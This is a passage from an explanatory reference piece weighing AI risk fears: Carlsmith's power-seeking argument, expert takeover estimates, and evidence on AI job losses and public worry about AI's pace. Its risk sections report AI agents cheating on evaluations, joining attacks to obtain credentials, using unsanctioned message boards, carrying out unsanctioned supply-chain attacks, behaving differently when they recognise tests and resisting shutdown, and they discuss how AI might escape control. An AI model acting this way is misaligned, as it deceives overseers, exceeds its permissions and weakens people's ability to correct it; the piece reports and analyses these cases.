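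Carlsmith gave this premise a 20% chance of being false, because narrow tools might do most jobs well enough that people would have little reason to build systems that plan. The spread of agents since then has made that less likely. People can also have a reason to build such systems without wanting planning for its own sake. Carlsmith compares this to a factory that can only make flammable tables, where demand for tables is still a reason to make flammable ones.

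Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that using AI widely is still a long way from putting it in charge. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and are particularly cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. A system would have to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, so one that seized resources to carry out a trivial instruction would fail long before it controlled anything important. They also think engineers have many ways to control a flawed system, such as limiting its access, monitoring it and building in automatic shut-offs.

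In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, published *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the writer Scott Alexander and others. It argues that people are already adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. Slow adoption elsewhere would also offer little protection if AI systems first became powerful inside the companies that build them, by speeding up AI research. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a dangerous system needs hospitals, banks and armies to trust it, or only its developer.

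The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project wrote that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems.

### Will some systems have aims nobody intended?

Developers reward a model for results they can measure, but they can't directly choose the aim it ends up with. A pupil judged only on test scores may learn the subject or learn to cheat, and the scores can look the same either way. The Hugging Face agents worked hard to pass, which is normally close to what their developer wanted but in this case was very different. This was not an isolated case, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of AI hacking ability.

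Carlsmith's stronger premise, however, is that safe systems will be *much harder* to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to deploy. An unsafe system isn't enough to prove this, because the developers' mistake might be easy to correct. Carlsmith gave the premise only a 40% chance of being true, partly because he thought that training models strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems before release.

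So far, later models give mixed evidence about whether the problem is getting easier to solve. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers replayed AISI's exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

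Models may recognise when they are being tested, which is a serious problem for everyone in this debate. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its results are poor evidence of how it will behave in actual use. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Paul Christiano says AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution, but that would mean relying on them before anyone knows how far to trust them.

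### Will they seek power?

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes. The incidents of 2026 are small examples. Some of the Hugging Face agents joined the attack to obtain login details and shared infrastructure, which are useful for passing an exercise by cheating. This is the pattern Carlsmith predicted, in which a system seeks power as a means to some other end. According to Rudaw, the UN's scientific panel on AI also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

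In IT Brief UK, the engineer Waseem Ahmed objects to the phrase "AI went rogue" for the AISI incident. The agent "did not turn evil", Ahmed says, and was pursuing its goal. Ahmed's objection is a useful correction to newspaper stories about robot revolts, but it doesn't weaken the argument here, because Carlsmith is worried about systems that pursue a goal past the limits people set for them.

The better objection is that these agents were only trying to get a pass mark, and a system whose goal ends with the exercise has no use for lasting power. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the METR investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they worked hard to mislead the scorer. besthub.dev's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, which summarises a METR risk report from before the attack, mentions no sign that the agents METR had examined sought long-term power.

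This reassurance is slightly weaker because some agents deliberately risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, so they were not working only for their own score. But some of those agents had impossible exercises and may have had little to lose.

The harm from a break-in at one company is also far below the trillion dollars of damage that the premise requires. By Carlsmith's figures, a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and more than the cost of the Chernobyl disaster. No trend in the harm from such incidents is long enough to extrapolate to that scale.

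### Will people fail to stop them?

So far, people have stopped these agents. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. The Hugging Face attack lasted longer. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems also continued after 13 July. In both cases the main difficulty seems to have been noticing the problem, and once people intervened, no agent could stop them from regaining control.

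More capable systems might be harder to stop even after people notice them misbehaving. Christiano suggests, in Gibbs's account, that an AI system could recruit human allies or play its opponents off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, people might not know whether the system was misbehaving or the government was abusing its power. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years, until seizing power was worth the risk. Competition increases the danger because a developer that spends time and money on safety can fall behind one that doesn't.

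However, every visible failure gives people a chance to improve their defences. Carlsmith expected such "warning shots" before any serious failure, and they were one of his main reasons for thinking that damage on the scale of a trillion dollars might never happen. AISI has since improved its monitoring and, according to Anthropic, no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot but thinks it might be the last one people get.

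The effect of the warnings depends on who receives them. AISI is a public body that exists to find such problems. A company racing its competitors has weaker reasons to slow down, and one careless developer could be enough. Still, nobody has seen an AI system successfully resist a determined real-world effort to shut it down, so this premise rests on reasoning about what more capable systems could do.

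### Would the result last?

Carlsmith includes permanence in the fifth premise, but it is a separate claim. If an AI system took over a country for a month, that would be a disaster, but not a permanent loss of control.

AI rule could last because software doesn't age and can copy itself. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backups that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer.

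But every AI system depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and people run most of them. An AI ruler would need their cooperation until robots could do the work. Rival AI systems might also fight each other, or people might keep some of their power in a compromise. Carlsmith doubts that such a compromise would be stable, because a system that had already gained power against people's wishes would have reasons to keep gaining more, but nobody has observations that settle the question.

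Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise leaves a small chance that losing power wouldn't be a catastrophe, as with the benevolent ruler in the previous section. Some people hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith is unconvinced, because a system built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it grew more intelligent.

### What experts think

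Expert estimates vary widely, partly because the experts are estimating different things. The table leaves out those who decline to give a number.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | no limit | median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 | over 10% |
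| Geoffrey Hinton | catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | about 10% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | 3 years | about 50% |

The survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 15% of those invited took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. The researchers answered in October 2023, long before the incidents described above.

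Its most revealing result is that two of its estimates are inconsistent. Researchers asked about AI causing human extinction or a similar loss of power gave a median probability of 5%. Others, asked about the same outcome happening *because people can't control AI*, gave a median of 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. If the researchers had worked out careful estimates, a few extra words in the question would be unlikely to double the median.

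Christiano's warning attracted more attention. Wells (2026), *Driverless*, reports on his lectures in Toronto that November, where he defined a takeover as AI systems "call[ing] the shots" on Earth, with people as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. This is very close to this reference's definition of subjugation. He said the risk of a takeover within three years was high. A week later, according to Constantin, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

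The subtitle of Wells's article says AI "will probably kill most of us". In the passages Wells quotes, Christiano makes a weaker claim, that many people would be reasonably likely to die *if* a takeover happened. He also said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause can still have a probability well below half.

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who hosted the lectures, shares the concern. In an earlier discussion, summarised in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave his figure of 20% but called all such numbers "just gut feelings".

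Large expert panels are more cautious about numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control altogether, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its *Preliminary Report* (2026), which found that no one can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). That finding is compatible with a risk of one in a thousand or one in two, so it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

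#### What the numbers can and cannot show

If a weather forecaster predicts a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting the wet days. Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover can't be tested this way because a takeover has never happened and might happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are therefore too unreliable to guide policy. Technical knowledge doesn't fully solve the problem, because several of Carlsmith's premises depend on how governments respond to a crisis, which an expert on neural networks may know little about.

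The average opinion among specialists in AI risk also partly reflects who chose to enter the field. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to spend their careers studying the danger, while people who think it is normal technology often work on something else. People who build AI for a living may have the opposite bias.

The estimates are still informative. They show that concern about a takeover is common among people who know the technology well, not only among film fans, but there is little agreement among the estimates. When an expert changes an estimate, it helps to know which observation caused the change, because others can then judge that observation themselves.

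### A verdict on each premise

The table lists the failure to stop AI systems separately from whether the outcome would be permanent. It leaves out whether the outcome would be bad, because no observation could settle that.

| Premise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches or exceeds people at tasks that bring power | Evidence for mathematics and hacking, extrapolation for politics and war | Results in the first two fields are strong, but nobody has seen AI win a real political or military contest |
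| People have reasons to deploy it widely | Evidence for wide use, extrapolation for real authority | Companies already use agents for long tasks, but people still make most high-stakes decisions |
| Some systems pursue aims their makers did not intend | Evidence | Several companies' models have done so in tests |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Speculation | Nobody has measured the difference, and newer models point in both directions |
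| Such systems seek power | Evidence on a small scale, speculation for a trillion dollars of damage | Agents have sought access and information to pass a test, with no sign of a lasting ambition |
| People fail to stop them | Speculation | People were slow to notice some incidents but regained control |
| The result lasts | Speculation | No AI system has ever held power over a society |

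## Losing work to AI

People can lose their jobs to AI that does only what it is told, because an employer only has to find it cheaper than a person. Job loss is the AI fear that Russians write about most and that the largest share of Americans report. The clearest sign of job loss from AI so far is that US companies are hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. The labour market as a whole shows no comparable damage. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

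People who say that AI will take jobs may mean any of five things:

1. AI does some of the tasks in a job. A solicitor lets it draft letters and spends more time with clients.
2. AI ends a particular person's job. The solicitor's firm dismisses the assistant who used to draft the letters.
3. A profession disappears, as lamplighters did when cities installed electric street lights.
4. Total employment falls, so fewer people have work of any kind.
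5. Work loses its worth as a source of income or standing. People still have jobs, but the jobs pay too little to live on or no longer earn anyone's respect.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. The dismissed assistant may find the same work at another firm. If all such jobs vanished, the former assistants might work in care homes instead, leaving total employment unchanged. The fifth claim doesn't depend on the fourth, since everyone could have a job and still earn very little.

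### What the polls ask

Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June poll of 4,531 US adults, in which 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. This is the second claim, extended to the whole household. A retired woman whose son works in a call centre can answer yes, so 53% is not the share of workers who fear for their own jobs.

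In the same month, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Of those surveyed, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. This is the fourth claim, and it measures what people think is likely, although the Center's article also describes the result as worry. People who answered "fewer" could have meant anything from a 1% fall to a collapse.

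King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) covers more of the five claims. In April, the pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 people in the UK, including 1,215 workers. Of the whole sample, 57% agreed that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, "leading to widespread unemployment". Another 17% chose the only other view offered, that AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, and 26% said they didn't know. Neither view fit people who expected a modest net loss of jobs.

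| Poll | What people judged | Measure | Result | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | AI puts them or someone in their household out of work | concern | 53% | AI ends my job |
| King's College London, workers | AI replaces their own job | concern | 38% | AI ends my job |
| King's College London | AI replaces computer programmers | judged likelihood | 21% | a profession disappears |
| Pew Research Center | AI leads to fewer US jobs over 20 years | judged likelihood | 71% | total employment falls |
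| King's College London | AI eliminates far more jobs than it creates | judged likelihood | 57% | total employment falls |
| King's College London | AI leaves young people worse off than their parents' generation for meaningful work | judged likelihood | 42% | work loses its worth |

About a fifth of the British public thought AI would replace programmers altogether, and another 25% thought it would only reduce their number. A headline that combined the two groups could wrongly suggest that nearly half of Britons expect AI to replace programmers.

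For the first claim, the King's researchers asked workers what they would do if AI took over the routine parts of their job. Some expected to learn new skills (22%) or do more meaningful work (20%), but 26% expected none of the benefits listed.

### Why people worry more about other people's jobs

Among British workers, 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but only 38% worried about AI replacing their own job. The Russian survey found a similar gap.

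These answers can all be reasonable. If AI eliminates one job in ten, everyone is right to expect job losses, and nine workers in ten are right to expect to keep their own job. Workers with secure jobs also have reason to worry about the economy, since a hairdresser loses customers when the local office closes.

People may also know too little about other people's jobs. A bookkeeper knows how much of the day goes to chasing missing receipts and calming clients, but sees only a graphic designer's finished poster, and software can make posters. This explanation of the gap seems plausible to me, but the polls didn't test it.

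A less flattering explanation is that people are too optimistic about themselves. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein found that American students, on average, thought they were less likely than their classmates to be fired from a job, which couldn't be true of them all. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the British survey, where 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think and 27% thought it had harmed their own.

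Still, workers have some sense of their own risk. Graduates, who do more of the office work that today's AI is good at, were more worried about their jobs than non-graduates (45% to 34%).

### Ten workers and a 25% gain

Suppose ten workers make 100 units of something, ten units each. AI then raises output per worker by 25%, to 12.5 units. The number of workers the firm needs is

units sold / units per worker

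If the firm still sells 100 units, it needs 100 / 12.5 = 8 workers, and two lose their jobs. If it sells 125 units, it needs all ten.

The extra sales could come from a lower price. If wages are the firm's only cost, each unit now costs 20% less to make, because 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Suppose the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers and they buy 25% more. Its revenue is then 125 × 0.8 = 100, the same as before. So in this simple case, the workers keep their jobs if customers keep spending the same total on the product.

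| After a 20% price cut, customers buy | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| no more than before | 100 | 8 |
| 12.5% more | 112.5 | 9 |
| 25% more | 125 | 10 |
| 50% more | 150 | 12 |

Economists call this response to price the *elasticity of demand*. It is why Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that higher productivity can either raise or lower employment in an occupation. Cheaper tax preparation would lead few households to file more returns, but many companies would order much more software if programmers cost less.

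Customers' willingness to buy more at a lower price protects jobs only if the price falls. A firm with no serious competitors may keep the savings from AI as profit. If a firm passes on all the savings but wages are only half of its costs, a 25% gain in output per worker lowers the price by about 10%, compared with 20% if wages were its only cost. Sales would still have to grow by 25% to keep the same number of workers employed.

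If AI raises output per worker tenfold, sales must grow tenfold to save every job. If AI does the whole job, the firm needs no workers for that job, however much it sells. Workers can suffer even when demand eventually recovers, because a firm can dismiss two workers in a month but may need years to find new customers.

Job losses at one firm don't show how total employment changes. If AI makes the firm's product cheaper, customers can spend the savings on restaurant meals, which creates work for cooks. A firm can also keep all its workers by taking business from a rival, which then dismisses workers of its own. An economist who looked only at the first firm would miss those job losses.

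In the King's survey, 59% of Britons thought companies would put the savings from AI into more AI, leading to further job losses, and only 15% thought companies would use them to hire people in new roles. Employers were more hopeful, but 51% still chose more AI, while 38% chose new roles.

### What AI can already do for pay

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

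The index compares AI's work with a person's work on the same project, so interest rates or a weak economy can't explain the result. This makes it strong evidence that AI can do paid work, including whole projects. It is much weaker evidence about employment, because a freelancer works from a brief to a finished product, while an employee also has to work out what the boss wants, remember last year's mistakes and deal with colleagues.

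An agent that matches a professional on four projects in ten falls short on the other six, so a client who can't tell which are which still needs someone to check the work. But the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and even clients who need that check may no longer hire a designer to do the work itself.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to see whether employers have reacted. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

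The main comparison is between people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups and people of the same age in the other three. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, and base pay hardly changed. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, since departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. If AI is the cause, the people affected were typically never hired, so polls that ask people whether they have lost a job to AI would not count them.

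#### What the 19% does not mean

The 19% shortfall could partly reflect young people choosing different occupations, so it doesn't show that AI has destroyed 19% of their jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the groups number 90 and 110. Everyone still has a job, but the shortfall is 1 − 90/110, or 18%.

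The real figures are similar to this example. In the sample, total employment fell by only 1.9% among people aged 22 to 25, and it grew in every older age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations. But a graduate who gives up on programming before getting a first job isn't counted as switching.

#### Rival explanations

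The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each of these factors, and this time compared only the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

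| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| none | 17.9 |
| sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| working from home | 15.2 |
| share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| all three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, though the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and suits factories better than offices. Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

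The education result is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

The pandemic complicates the picture further, because exposed occupations boomed during it. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, has fallen about 30 points from its 2020 peak. The first 13 or so points only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its level before the boom.

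A bigger reason for caution is that the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations.

The best evidence that AI is involved is that young people's employment fell most where people use AI to automate tasks, and showed no similar decline where they use it mainly as an assistant. High interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found tentative evidence of slower hiring of young people. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in the US, but by an uncertain amount. Brynjolfsson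 and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

If AI is causing the fall in hiring, firms that use it should be cutting hiring more than firms that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2024, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

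Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (change among adopters) − (change among non-adopters)

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in workers' earnings and hours and found that chatbots had effects close to zero. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement did earn about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before chatbots arrived.

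Young people's employment had also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but it had fallen just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots. About 43% of workplaces did encourage them. Even if all of these had seen the largest fall consistent with the data, a third of a percentage point, chatbots would account for only about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the roughly 0.6-point decline in young workers' share of employment.

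Work did change inside the firms. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and around 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots took on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. This is good evidence for the first claim and against the second, at least up to the end of 2024.

The Danish result doesn't refute the American one. The Danish data end 18 months earlier, before agents could do much freelance work, and the American gap has widened since. The Danish comparison could also miss harm that affects both groups of firms. An employer that hasn't adopted AI may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work. An adopting firm may expand at the expense of a rival, as in the example of the ten workers. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers were small, partly because 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI hadn't affected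 their earnings. That is reassuring about people who had jobs, but the survey didn't include people who never got one.

### The economy as a whole

Monthly job figures are poor evidence about AI because they can swing sharply and be revised later. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The initial figure for October was a gain of 165,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). The Labor Department then took 78,000 jobs, 13 times November's loss, off its September and October figures, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports.

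Unemployment is steadier, and it doesn't support the fear of mass job loss. But it includes only people who are looking for work, so a graduate who gives up looking is no longer counted. In Carbonaro's article, the economist Bill Adams also points out that unemployment can stay low while the country creates few jobs, because the workforce is ageing and immigration is supplying fewer workers. Low unemployment is therefore stronger evidence against a large wave of dismissals than against a slow loss of openings.

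Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report that finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than there would be if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The comparison group in that report is a projection of an earlier trend, and nobody knows whether that trend would have continued without AI. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. But the pattern fits the payroll study, in which firms hired fewer people instead of laying off existing staff.

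Forecasters don't expect a sudden change. Carbonaro cites three forecasts for US unemployment in 2027, which range from 4.1% to 4.5%.

### What employers say when they cut jobs

Layoff announcements seem to offer more direct evidence, because employers give their reasons. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts these announcements in the US. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 planned cuts in November, more than 16 times October's number. From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, which was 21% of all cuts and 160% more than a year earlier.

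Even so, total announced job cuts fell 41% from the same period of 2025, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. The cuts blamed on AI amount to fewer than one in a thousand US jobs, and some are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the jobs would have gone anyway. Employers also have reasons to give a misleading explanation, since "we are reorganising around AI" sounds better to investors than "our sales are falling". In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) said in its headline that the labour data didn't support blaming AI.

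The count could also be too low. It leaves out jobs that employers never advertise, where the payroll study found the damage. In the King's survey of 506 British employers, 22% said they had made people redundant or reduced hiring because of AI, as did 29% of the large ones. Some may credit AI because they like to think of themselves as modern, but it is unlikely that all of them are wrong.

A wider range of employers blamed AI for layoffs in November, though one month is too short to show a trend. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that these employers included consumer products makers and insurers, "not just technology companies".

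### Has automation always created new work?

People have feared losing work to machines for centuries, but total employment has kept growing. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", though he thought it would be temporary. In 1964, *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson from a group of American scholars and activists, said that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. US unemployment then fell from about 5% to 3.5% by 1969.

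Past machines destroyed many jobs, but people found new things to pay each other for. *New Frontiers* (Autor and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed those jobs, so being unable to name the jobs of 2060 is a poor reason to think there won't be any.

This history is good evidence against the fourth claim but does little to refute the second or third. Many of the Luddites were right about their own trades. Wages can also lag behind output for decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the historian Robert Allen reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 could have worked a whole lifetime without seeing much of the benefit.

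The strongest reply to the historical argument is that AI may also do the new work. A power loom could weave, but it couldn't do the office work that railways created. In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Railways at first created more work for horses, which hauled goods to and from stations. Then lorries could do that work too, and the number of horses and mules on US farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

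There are already small signs of this with AI. Danish workers reported checking AI's output as one of their new tasks, but humans may not keep all of that work. The people who investigated the AI incidents of July 2026 needed AI to read the transcripts.

Economists' standard answer is that people can find work even if machines are better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour a computer can produce £200 of design or £50 of bookkeeping, while a person can produce £10 of design or £20 of bookkeeping. If computers are scarce, it pays to use them for design and leave the bookkeeping to the person.

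If the answer is right, people will still have work, but it might not pay a living wage. If computers become so plentiful that an hour of computer time costs £2, AI can do £50 worth of bookkeeping for £2. The £20 worth that a person does would then sell for about 80 pence. The fourth claim would be false because the person still has a job, but the fifth would be true because the job doesn't pay enough to live on.

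Horses are an imperfect comparison, since people can retrain, vote and own shares in the companies that replace them. Customers may also keep paying for a human nurse or musician because they prefer a human. No one knows whether that would provide enough work for everyone.

### A verdict on each claim

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI does some tasks of a job | Evidence | Workers use it daily, and agents match professionals on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index |
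| AI ends my job | Evidence for some people, extrapolation for most | Some employers say they have cut jobs because of AI, but the measured losses are mainly in the hiring of young people |
| A profession disappears | Extrapolation | Overall employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% in the ADP sample, but a profession that stops hiring beginners will shrink as its members retire |
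| Total employment falls | Speculation | Nobody has observed it, and past automation didn't cause it, but no past machine could do so much of the new work |
| Work loses its worth | Speculation | Base pay in exposed occupations has hardly moved. US wages grew by 3.0% in the year to November 2026, with inflation near 4%, but nothing ties that loss to AI |

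## Change that comes too fast

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and several measurements confirm that its abilities are growing quickly. There is much less evidence that the speed itself has harmed anyone. "Too fast" can also refer to any of four speeds:

- *ability*: how quickly AI systems become able to do new things
- *adoption*: how quickly people and firms start using them
- *relearning*: how quickly a person has to pick up new skills
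- *response*: how quickly laws, schools and other institutions adapt

Suppose an AI model can translate contracts as well as a professional by March, and law firms are using it by autumn. A translator who wants to become a paralegal needs two years of training, and the local college updates its courses every five years. The translator is in trouble because the model improved and firms adopted it within months, while retraining and updating courses take years. The change would have been much easier to cope with if all of these had moved at the same pace, fast or slow.

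### Fast change and accelerating change

Change is fast if a lot happens each year. It is accelerating if more happens each year than the year before. Here is a series of each kind:

- fast: 100, 200, 300, 400, 500
- accelerating: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16

The fast series grows by 100 every year, so anyone can plan for it. The accelerating series doubles every year and looks harmless at first. After ten years it is still behind, at 1,024 to the fast series' 1,100, but a year later it is far ahead, at 2,048 to 1,200.

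AI researchers often use the word "acceleration" more strictly. They call repeated doubling a steady trend if each doubling takes the same time, and call it acceleration only when the doublings come closer together. In the yearly series 1, 2, 8, 64, for example, the number doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third. Two people can therefore agree on the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 but disagree about whether they show progress accelerating.

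### An older form of the fear

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that people suffer stress and disorientation when they face "too much change in too short a time". He thought even welcome changes could make people ill if they came too fast.

Toffler drew on the work of the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave people points for recent events in their lives, such as 50 for marriage and 47 for being fired. People with more points were somewhat more likely to fall ill. But *Desirable versus Undesirable Life Events* (Vinokur and Selzer, 1975) found that distress correlated with unwelcome events rather than with the total amount of change. If that is right, people who say AI is moving too fast may mainly dislike where it is going.

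### What people mean by "too fast"

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC published on 8 October, 64% of US adults thought AI in the US was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September, online and by telephone, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

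These answers are about the pace of AI development, which is closest to how fast AI's abilities grow, but "too fast" doesn't name a harm. People can choose that answer because they fear for their jobs, their children or the survival of humanity. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, worries most about job losses, including his own. He pictures self-driving trucks running day and night, and he would have little reason to feel better if those trucks were easy to learn about.

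The polls agree that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but they can't show whether the majority is growing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, seven months before the prominent warnings of September. The apparent stability of the figure may be misleading, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while the answers reported in the AP-NORC poll account for almost everyone. Among Pew's respondents who took a position, the share was 75% (63 / (63 + 19 + 2)). YouGov (2026) found 71% in May.

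#### Why so few Russians worried about it

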